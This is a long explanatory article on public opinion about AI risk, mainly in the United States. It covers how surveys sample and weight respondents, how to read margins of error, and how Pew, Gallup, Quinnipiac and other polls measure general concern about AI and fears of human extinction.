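# Public opinion on AI risk, and how people in the technology industry misdescribe it

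## Who is being asked, and what a survey can show

Public opinion on AI risk is what people believe artificial intelligence (AI) may do to their work, their country and the human species. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, most of them American. Pollsters have asked people whether they worry about AI in general, whether they fear for human survival, how much AI matters to them compared with other political issues, whether they expect it to eliminate jobs in the country, and whether they expect it to eliminate their own. One person can answer these questions differently. An electrician may expect AI to eliminate office jobs across the country but not worry about losing work wiring houses. People in the technology industry sometimes misdescribe public opinion by treating these questions as if they were the same.

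### The groups involved

In American surveys, the general public usually means people aged 18 and over who live outside prisons and other institutions. Tradespeople do skilled manual work such as plumbing, carpentry or car repair. Non-technical professionals, such as teachers, nurses, lawyers and accountants, have jobs that need training, but not in computing. Both groups are part of the general public, so any national sample includes some of them, but it seldom includes enough plumbers to draw conclusions about them as a group.

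Pollsters therefore fall back on broad categories. In a 2017 survey with Northeastern University, Gallup classed workers as white-collar if their industry was largely salaried and blue-collar if it employed mostly hourly wage earners. These categories are crude because a nurse may earn an hourly wage and a master electrician a salary. Even so, among workers who expected AI to change life fundamentally, 78% of the white-collar group thought the changes would be good, compared with 68% of the blue-collar group. Researchers have mostly not studied narrower groups. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, and the overwhelming majority of those studies targeted US adults as a whole rather than, say, workers whose jobs automation might take.

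AI insiders are the company executives, researchers, safety advocates and commentators who build, fund, study or campaign about AI for a living. They disagree about a lot, so a remark by one executive is poor evidence of what researchers believe. The AI safety community consists of the insiders, both researchers and advocates, who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. When any insider says what the public fears, they are stating a second-order belief (a belief about what other people believe), and the way to check it is to ask the public.

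### Random samples and volunteers

A probability sample is drawn at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, surveys a standing panel that it recruits in this way. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the process for its June 2026 survey on AI. Pew mails letters to randomly chosen households on a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It invites the adult in each household with the next birthday, so that the most interested member can't volunteer instead. People who accept join the panel and answer surveys online or by phone for a small payment. Pew invited 4,069 panel members to take the June survey, and 3,488 responded.

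An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay, often after seeing an online advertisement or a rewards site. It costs much less than a probability sample, and most research on AI opinion uses it. Of 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues give figures, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match the population. The word "representative" in a paper doesn't help much in judging its sample. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently.

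Neither kind of sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose college graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of adults. The pollster corrects the proportions by counting each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. Pew does this for many traits at once, including age, education, race, religion, party, internet use, volunteering and vote in the 2024 election. Weighting can only correct imbalances in traits that the pollster has measured. If people who distrust technology tend to throw the letter away, and their distrust is unrelated to any of the measured traits, they will still be underrepresented after weighting.

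### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of error measures how far a result may stray from the truth merely because the pollster questioned some people and not all. For a simple random sample of n people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, and there the formula shrinks to 0.98/√n. With 3,488 people the square root is about 59, and the margin comes to 1.66 percentage points, or roughly ±1.7.

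Pew reports a margin of ±1.8 points, wider than it would be for a simple random sample of the same size. Pew deliberately surveyed extra Asian American adults and then weighted the answers, and unequal weights make the estimates less precise. The 3,488 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 3,000. When Pew reports that 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 50% to 54%. Margins are wider for smaller groups, at ±2.8 for Republicans and those who lean Republican and ±2.6 for Democrats and those who lean Democratic. A gap between the parties has to exceed about 3.8 points (the square root of 2.8² + 2.6²) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

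Larger samples narrow the margin of error less than one might expect. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the preceding survey of the same panel gives 9,750 respondents and a margin of ±1.4, so nearly three times as many people narrowed the margin by less than half a point. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), with 5,119 respondents, falls in between. Heavy adjustment can also greatly reduce precision, as it did in the telephone survey of 805 adults behind the Monmouth University Poll (2023). Some pollsters report a margin even for samples that were not drawn at random. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) reports ±2.6, although YouGov builds its samples from an opt-in panel.

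| Survey | Respondents | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Simple random sample with the reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | about 3,000 |
| Pew Research Center, May–June 2026 | 9,750 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 | about 4,900 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 | about 3,800 |
| Monmouth University Poll, January 2023 | 805 | ±3.5 | ±5.7 | about 300 |
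| YouGov, June 2023 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.6 | about 1,400, if the volunteers behaved like a random sample |

### What the margin leaves out

Most people whom Pew approaches never take part. About 12% respond to the recruitment survey, and 74% of those whom Pew then invites to join the panel agree. Of those who joined, 40% were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the panel members invited that month answered. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. The results may still be accurate, since the 3% may think much as the others do, but the ±1.8-point margin of error does not include any error from differences between the two groups.

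Elections show how much this and other errors matter, because the polls can be compared with the votes. According to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), the real error is often about double the reported margin. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 election polls with the results and found that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, where 5% should have. The doubling doesn't apply exactly to polls about AI, since election pollsters must also guess who will vote, but polls about AI can never be checked against a vote count. Doubling the margin is therefore a sensible precaution, and most of the big findings are large enough to hold up under it, though a two-point change from one year to the next is not.

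Question wording can also affect the results. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained what they do; from 2022 on it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) presents the answers to both versions as one series. The change probably had little effect, because the share of people more concerned than excited was 37% under the old wording and 38% under the new one a year later. The answer options can matter more. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people choose a middle answer if the pollster offers one, and 37% did so in Pew's June survey.

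Some respondents also make up their minds during the interview. When Monmouth polled Americans by phone in April 2015, 30% had never heard the term artificial intelligence and 35% had heard nothing about recent developments in it. After hearing a one-sentence definition, only 4% said they did not know whether AI would do more good or more harm, and only 1% did not know whether they were worried that it could threaten the existence of the human race. Many of those answers probably did not exist before the call. More people say they are unsure when pollsters offer that option. In June 2026, 14% chose "not sure" when Pew listed it as an answer to a question about AI and jobs.

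### How an opt-in poll went wrong

In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts that the result made international news. Pew then asked 5,140 adults on its randomly recruited panel the same question, word for word. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed, compared with 20% in the opt-in poll. Pew has a stake in the comparison, since it was defending its own method. But a difference in wording can't explain the gap, and the opt-in poll had also found almost half of young adults opposed to legal abortion, about twice the share other pollsters find.

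Pew attributes this to bogus respondents, people who click through surveys for the reward and tend to say yes. They often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they held a license to operate a nuclear submarine. Such respondents distort the results most for rare opinions. If one respondent in ten says yes to everything, an opinion that half the population holds comes out at 55%, while an opinion that 3% hold comes out at nearly 13%, more than four times the true figure.

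Filtering such people out is hard. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents, 10% of whom said they had visited the International Space Station. Trap questions like that one caught 18% of the sample, and removing those people nearly eliminated the habit of answering yes to everything. The quality of written answers improved only somewhat. Matching respondents to voter records backfired because most of the people it removed were honest but would not give a name and address.

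None of this makes opt-in polls worthless. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at Pew, allows in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that they can come close to probability polls when the question is what all adults think of some broad matter. An opt-in figure for how many adults worry about AI is therefore probably usable. One for how many people under 30 hold some extreme view about it deserves little trust until a random sample confirms it. AI may make matters worse, since a fraudster can now have software fill in surveys by the hundred, though a study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots had not yet done so on any scale. (Two of its authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents.)

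### Three ways to misdescribe the public

The simplest way to turn a sound survey into a false claim about the public is to misreport its result. In its 2017 survey, Gallup found that 76% of Americans expected AI to change life fundamentally, and that 77% of *those people* expected the changes to be good. Someone who writes that 77% of Americans were optimistic has left out the condition, since 77% of that group is only about 59% of Americans. Leaving out an answer can be just as misleading. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Reported alone, those two numbers make the public look more pessimistic than it was, because another 43% thought the risks and benefits were about equal.

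A writer can also quote the number correctly but infer more from it than the question supports. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Roser restates this as 73% who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a small and perhaps fair inference, but it still goes from a feeling about a possibility to a belief about the world. The question does not support the much stronger claim that 73% *expect* AI to threaten human survival.

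The remaining mistake is to treat one group's views as everyone's, and AI insiders are especially likely to make it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI in 2018, found that 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of people without it. An engineer who judged the country by colleagues would have greatly overestimated support. A commentator who treats angry replies on social media as national opinion makes the same mistake in another direction.

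### From occasional questions to constant polling

American pollsters were asking about AI long before chatbots. Monmouth took its question on whether AI would do more good or harm from a 1987 survey, and first repeated it in 2015. In 2017, Gallup surveyed a random sample of 3,297 adults by mail. Zhang and Dafoe's survey of June 2018 was an early academic one, covering jobs, trust, arms races and thirteen problems of AI governance. It did not use a probability sample. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to 2,000 who resembled the adult population. The timing may also have affected the answers. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the interviews came shortly after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook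 users. Surveillance and data privacy ranked among the respondents' top concerns.

Pew began its series on concern and excitement in November 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, and by the end of January 2023, when Monmouth polled again, 60% of Americans had heard of such products. On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement brought existential risk into the headlines, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. YouGov was running a poll on AI two days after the statement.

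By 2026 such polls were routine. Pew asked a random sample of Americans about AI in February and June, Quinnipiac in March and September, Gallup with Bentley University in May, the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July, and Ipsos in October. Roser compared results from all five organizations in November and found more negative than positive views in every one, however the pollsters worded the question.

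## General concern about AI

Polls reporting that Americans are concerned about AI usually measure the balance between concern and excitement. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. A mildly uneasy person with no excitement gives the same answer as someone who lies awake worrying about AI, so the results show how many people are more concerned than excited but not how concerned they are. Pew also doesn't specify what the concern is about, so one respondent may be thinking of faked videos and another of a grandchild's homework.

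Concern in this sense differs from fear, opposition and refusal to use AI. Fear is about something specific, such as losing a job. Opposition is a view about what others should do, for example that hospitals should not let AI diagnose patients. Refusal is a decision about one's own behavior. People who are concerned about AI can still use it every day, and lack of interest can be enough reason to avoid it.

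Pew's June 2026 survey, which also asked respondents about medicine, shows that people can be concerned about AI without opposing its use. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yet respondents were generally open to AI doing both administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the work. They were most receptive to AI translating for patients and least receptive to AI deciding insurance claims. They largely objected to AI working unsupervised, so the 60% figure alone might lead a hospital manager to conclude wrongly that patients wanted no AI at all.

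Complaints about the pace of AI also need careful interpretation, because a person can want AI to advance more slowly and still want it to advance. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

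### Pew's series, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest regular series on concern about AI. The last column of the table below excludes people who chose the middle answer or didn't answer.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Concerned, among those who took a side |
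|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 67% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 72% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 84% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 82% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 83% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern occurred between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since then the share of concerned people has moved by no more than two points, which sampling error alone could explain. Americans do worry more than in 2021, but it is wrong to say that they worry more every year. The jump coincided with ChatGPT's first year and with the researchers' statement on extinction, but annual surveys are too infrequent to show whether either contributed to it.

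In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of people who believe that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Pew recorded no such dip. The difference is too large to attribute to sampling error. One possible reason is that Gallup asks people to judge AI's effect on society, while Pew asks how they feel about it, and people may revise judgments more readily than feelings. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to infer a change in public opinion from either series alone.

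Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans in Gallup's survey who said that AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, so a lower opinion of AI's abilities does not explain why some people turned negative. Trust in businesses that use AI did fall, from 31% to 27% in a year. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all in those businesses rose from 29% to 41%.

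### What the wording does

The five surveys that Roser compared all used probability samples. Quinnipiac phoned 1,397 adults at randomly generated numbers. Pew, Gallup (3,270 respondents), Ipsos (2,545) and Annenberg (1,320) used online panels whose members they had recruited at random. Negative views led in all five surveys, but the size of the lead depended heavily on which answers people could choose from, as three of the surveys show.

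| Survey, 2026 | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer | Negative, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% | 85% |
| Gallup, May | 39% more harm than good | 52% | 9% | 81% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% more harm than good | none | 34% | 62% |

Someone could make the public look almost unanimous by quoting the 85% or divided by quoting the 62%, and either way would be reporting a sound survey correctly.

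The 9% positive share in Pew's survey is more likely due to the middle answer than to the wording. Pew asked about excitement, which is a stronger feeling than concern, and satisfied users of AI may not feel excited about it. But Gallup asked about harm and good instead, and its positive share was also 9%.

Offering a middle answer in a poll can make opinion on AI look more lopsided, because it keeps people without a definite view out of the positive and negative counts. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about AI's harm and good, but only Gallup offered a middle answer. The negative share was 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, and the positive share was 25 points higher. If the two had polled the same people with otherwise identical questions, about three in five of those who took a side only when there was no middle answer would have chosen the positive one (25 out of 41). That would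 suggest that people with a definite view of AI are mostly negative, while people without one lean slightly positive when pressed to choose. The three-in-five figure is only an illustration, since the polls differed in other ways, including that Quinnipiac polled by phone and two months earlier.

The Ipsos survey fits this account, at least for people with strong views. In it, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

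### Age, sex and party

The national figure has stayed steady, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. The percentages below, also from Pew Research Center, are the shares of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
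| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Among adults under 30, concern rose by 16 points in two years, and excitement fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and they are now the least worried of the four age groups. Through 2024, each older group was more worried than the one below it, but by 2026 this was no longer true. A change of a few points in a single year means little in groups this small, but concern has risen in each of the last two surveys among adults under 30 and fallen in each of the last three among people aged 50 to 64.

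Gallup asked a different question and found the same change among young adults. The share of under-30s who believe that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and the latest rise was the largest in any age group. Because two random-sample surveys with different wordings agree, this is one of the better-supported findings about recent opinion. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 37% of young adults expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, compared with 28% of people aged 50 and over. Young adults also became more pessimistic about jobs over the same period, which may partly explain their worry.

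Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found women more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI in some countries but not all. In Britain, one of the countries with a clear gap, 47% of women were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of men.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal from a few years ago. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were about even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later the figures were 49% and 56%. If the parties are about equal in size, a 15-point gap around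 the 2023 average of 52% implies that close to 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats were concerned that year. On that estimate, concern has since fallen by about ten points among Republicans and risen by about as much among Democrats.

The seven-point gap in 2026 is wider than the 3.8 points that sampling error would readily explain, but it falls short of the 7.6 points required by a more cautious test that doubles the margins of error. Other polls make the reversal more credible. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Because the sample was opt-in, the exact size of that gap is less reliable than its direction.

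The change of president in January 2025 is the obvious explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from two questions that Pew Research Center asked in both 2024 and February 2026. Under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Under President Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Views of companies also split. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split over AI companies in the Axios Harris poll and notes that it coincided with an administration that favors deregulation and building more AI infrastructure.

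Some Democrats who express concern about AI are probably expressing their opinion of who is in charge of it. But politics may not be the whole explanation. Young adults lean Democratic, so their growing worry would have raised the level of concern among Democrats somewhat under any president. Among Republicans, as among Democrats, only about one person in ten is more excited than concerned about AI.

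### Using AI and worrying about it

Many more Americans use AI than when Pew Research Center began its series. In February 2026, 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between, which may account for part of the rise. About a quarter used them daily. The share who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though that question also changed in the last year. Over those three years, overall concern about AI stayed the same, but it rose among young adults, who use chatbots most.

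Most chatbot users say that chatbots help their productivity. Among all adults, 30% said that using chatbots helps their productivity and 5% said that it hurts. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, the 30% is roughly three in five users. Opinion was more closely divided on creativity, with 21% of adults saying that chatbots help and 11% saying that they hurt.

People were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. When Pew asked about the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good. For their own lives, 31% expected it to be bad and 23% expected it to be good. A person can find AI useful and still expect it to harm society.

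Ambivalence also explains some of the middle answers, though perhaps not all of them. People who feel both hope and dread can honestly tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited. So can people who have never thought much about AI, because Pew's question has no answer for those who feel neither. In the February survey, which let respondents say they were unsure, 13% were unsure about AI's effect on society and 19% about its effect on themselves. Some of the 37% who gave the middle answer in June were probably unsure too. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth annual international survey on AI by the polling company Ipsos, gives more direct evidence of mixed feelings. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness about AI were nearly equal, and often the same people felt both.

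### How far the American picture generalizes

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. These medians weight every country equally, so they are not world averages. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited. Only Italy matched that share (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025), though Australia, Brazil and Greece came close. The shares were lowest in India (19%) and South Korea (16%). The American figure came from a separate survey that Pew ran in June 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025), so the order of the countries at the top means little.

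Opinion in other countries tends to lean toward worry, as it does in the United States, but less strongly. People who were mainly excited about AI were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries, but in 15 of them the largest group was in the middle. Among people who took a side, the worried outnumbered the excited by about two to one in the median country, compared with five to one in the United States.

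In most countries, people aged 50 and over were more worried about AI than people under 35. In Greece, the figures were 59% and 18%. The gap in the United States was already small in 2025, before the latest rise in concern among young people. In many countries, people who were online less often were also more worried. In Greece, 52% of them were, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. Polls conducted only online will tend to understate concern in such countries.

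Other survey questions produce more positive results. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Brazil's results vary widely between surveys. In Pew's, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, which placed Brazil among the most worried countries surveyed. Yet when the polling firm Public First asked in 2026 whether AI would be good for society, Brazil was among the most optimistic countries, behind Nigeria, Vietnam and India (GZERO Media, 2026). Perhaps many Brazilians expect AI to help the country but are still uneasy about it. A claim that "the world" fears or welcomes AI therefore means little unless readers know which question was asked.

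Most international surveys agree that people in rich countries worry more. Pew repeated its study in 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup found a similar pattern and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West", because the wealthy countries with the most fear for the future also tended to have many daily AI users (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). American results are therefore a better guide to Australia or Italy than to Nigeria, though rich South Korea is a clear exception.

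*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compared answers from 29 countries to questions about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Filipinos were the most worried on all three. Americans have a reputation for worrying about AI, but their discomfort varied with the use. It was above average for driverless cars and close to average for robotic surgery. The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026 (in 2024 for the United States), so some of the answers are already old.

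Bautista and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in these attitudes lies between countries and how much between people in the same country. Only about 5% to 7% lay between countries. That sounds as if nationality hardly matters, but a small share of the variation can go with large differences in national averages. In the usual formula for this kind of model, the share is

s² / (s² + 3.29),

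where s is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the countries on the model's log-odds scale, and 3.29 stands for the variation among individuals. A share of 6% gives an s of about 0.46. On average, 57% of people were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. A country one standard deviation below that average would have about 46% uncomfortable, and a country one standard deviation above it about 68%. National averages can differ by that much even though most of the disagreement is among neighbors.

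## Fear that AI could threaten human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Quinnipiac's May poll reached 1,316 adults by phone and had a margin of error of ±3.4 points (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If the September sample was about as large, an error of twice that margin would still leave about two-thirds of adults concerned.

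The poll followed weeks of alarming news. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that days later a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

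The news may have raised the 73% figure, but Americans' overall judgment of AI hardly changed. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

### From concern to expectation

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Most people who insure their house against fire don't expect it to burn down. Human survival matters so much that someone who sees a one in a thousand chance of AI ending it can say "very concerned" as honestly as someone who puts the chance at one in two. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to say yes, since "could potentially" covers nearly anything possible.

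Rethink Priorities, a research organization, raised this problem in 2023 about a similar YouGov question. A respondent who says "concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that it makes them anxious. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and probability separately in an online poll of 2,444 American adults that April. It found that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. YouGov had just found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Some people evidently express concern when a pollster asks but rarely think about the subject otherwise.

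Another September poll suggests that most Americans believe the risk is real, as well as being concerned about it. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. These labels have no fixed probabilities, so "moderate" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. The 17% is also less reliable than the 63%. If Public First used an opt-in sample, as most online pollsters do, careless respondents could make up a good part of the 17%.

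It is much less certain how many people think extinction is likely, rather than just a risk, because the polls disagree. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from May 29 to June 3, 2026 thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The two polls sampled different populations and worded the question differently, but a gap of 26 points suggests that many people have no settled estimate.

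The Yahoo poll also found that 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, SmarterArticles reports. Yet 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have called both outcomes likely. Both could be true, because people can lose control of a machine less intelligent than themselves, but it is doubtful that a quarter of Americans had that distinction in mind.

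Respondents also use "likely" loosely when asked about human extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public says this about aliens, the 44% for AI can't be the share who expect AI to kill everyone.

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes toward AI, tested two wordings in a 2023 survey. It found that 52% of respondents were concerned about "the possibility" that AI would end the human race, and 48% were concerned that AI "is likely to" cause human extinction. Taken literally, the second statement is much stronger, and many people who accept the first should reject it. The difference of only four points suggests that respondents were mostly expressing general unease about AI.

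### Putting a time limit on the question

Far fewer people call extinction likely when pollsters specify a period. Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years and within fifty. 9% said it was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer. YouGov's 44% from the same month is higher partly because its question set no deadline, so someone who thinks AI might end humanity in the year 2500 could truthfully call extinction likely. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which probably attracted people who would otherwise have said "somewhat likely".

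People might understate their fear of extinction to avoid looking hysterical, or exaggerate it to avoid looking naive. To check, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to estimate what share of other Americans would call extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both somewhat above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Respondents may have understated their own fear a little, or overestimated other people's.

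| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
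| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |

The polls in the table differ in year as well as wording, and the two lowest figures are the oldest. Rethink Priorities' questions might well produce higher numbers if asked today. But the 2026 polls alone range from 27% to 73%.

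All of these polls express probabilities in words. National pollsters seldom ask the public for a percentage, which would be easier to compare with the estimates that AI researchers give. Zhang and Dafoe also used words in their 2018 survey. They asked Americans to suppose that machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, and then to judge the effect on humanity. Twelve percent chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which gave human extinction as a possible example.

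### Compared with other harms

In the September poll, Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents (programs that act on their own) harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. The 19-point gap is far larger than sampling error would explain.

Since 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and only 33% said that autonomous agents were the greater worry, at least 40% were concerned about survival but did not give that answer. Many of them may have been picturing a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. Researchers' warnings that month were largely about AI escaping human control, so a person could share the researchers' alarm for different reasons.

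The forced choice doesn't separate extinction from lesser harms, however. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a deadly virus belongs with the 52%, and may be thinking of human extinction. People who chose misuse may also worry about autonomous AI. In a CBS News poll the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to *Will AI harm humans?*. The share who worry about autonomous agents at all is therefore much larger than the 33% who consider them the *greater* danger.

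AI ranked even lower when Rethink Priorities asked respondents in 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%. Climate change came second, and AI came last of the five specific threats with 4%, behind asteroid impacts and pandemics (8%). Republicans picked AI slightly more often than Democrats did (6% and 3%), apparently because fewer of them picked climate change. The ranking shows only how the threats compare, so a person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity will still pick nuclear war if they give it 11%. The poll is also more than three years old. But it shows that hardly anyone considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, even when nearly half the country told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

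An open-ended question is a stricter test of this fear, because respondents have to think of extinction themselves. In 2021, Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. Of these, 19% mentioned the loss of jobs and 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people. Few people were discussing extinction in public at the time, so the second figure might be higher now.

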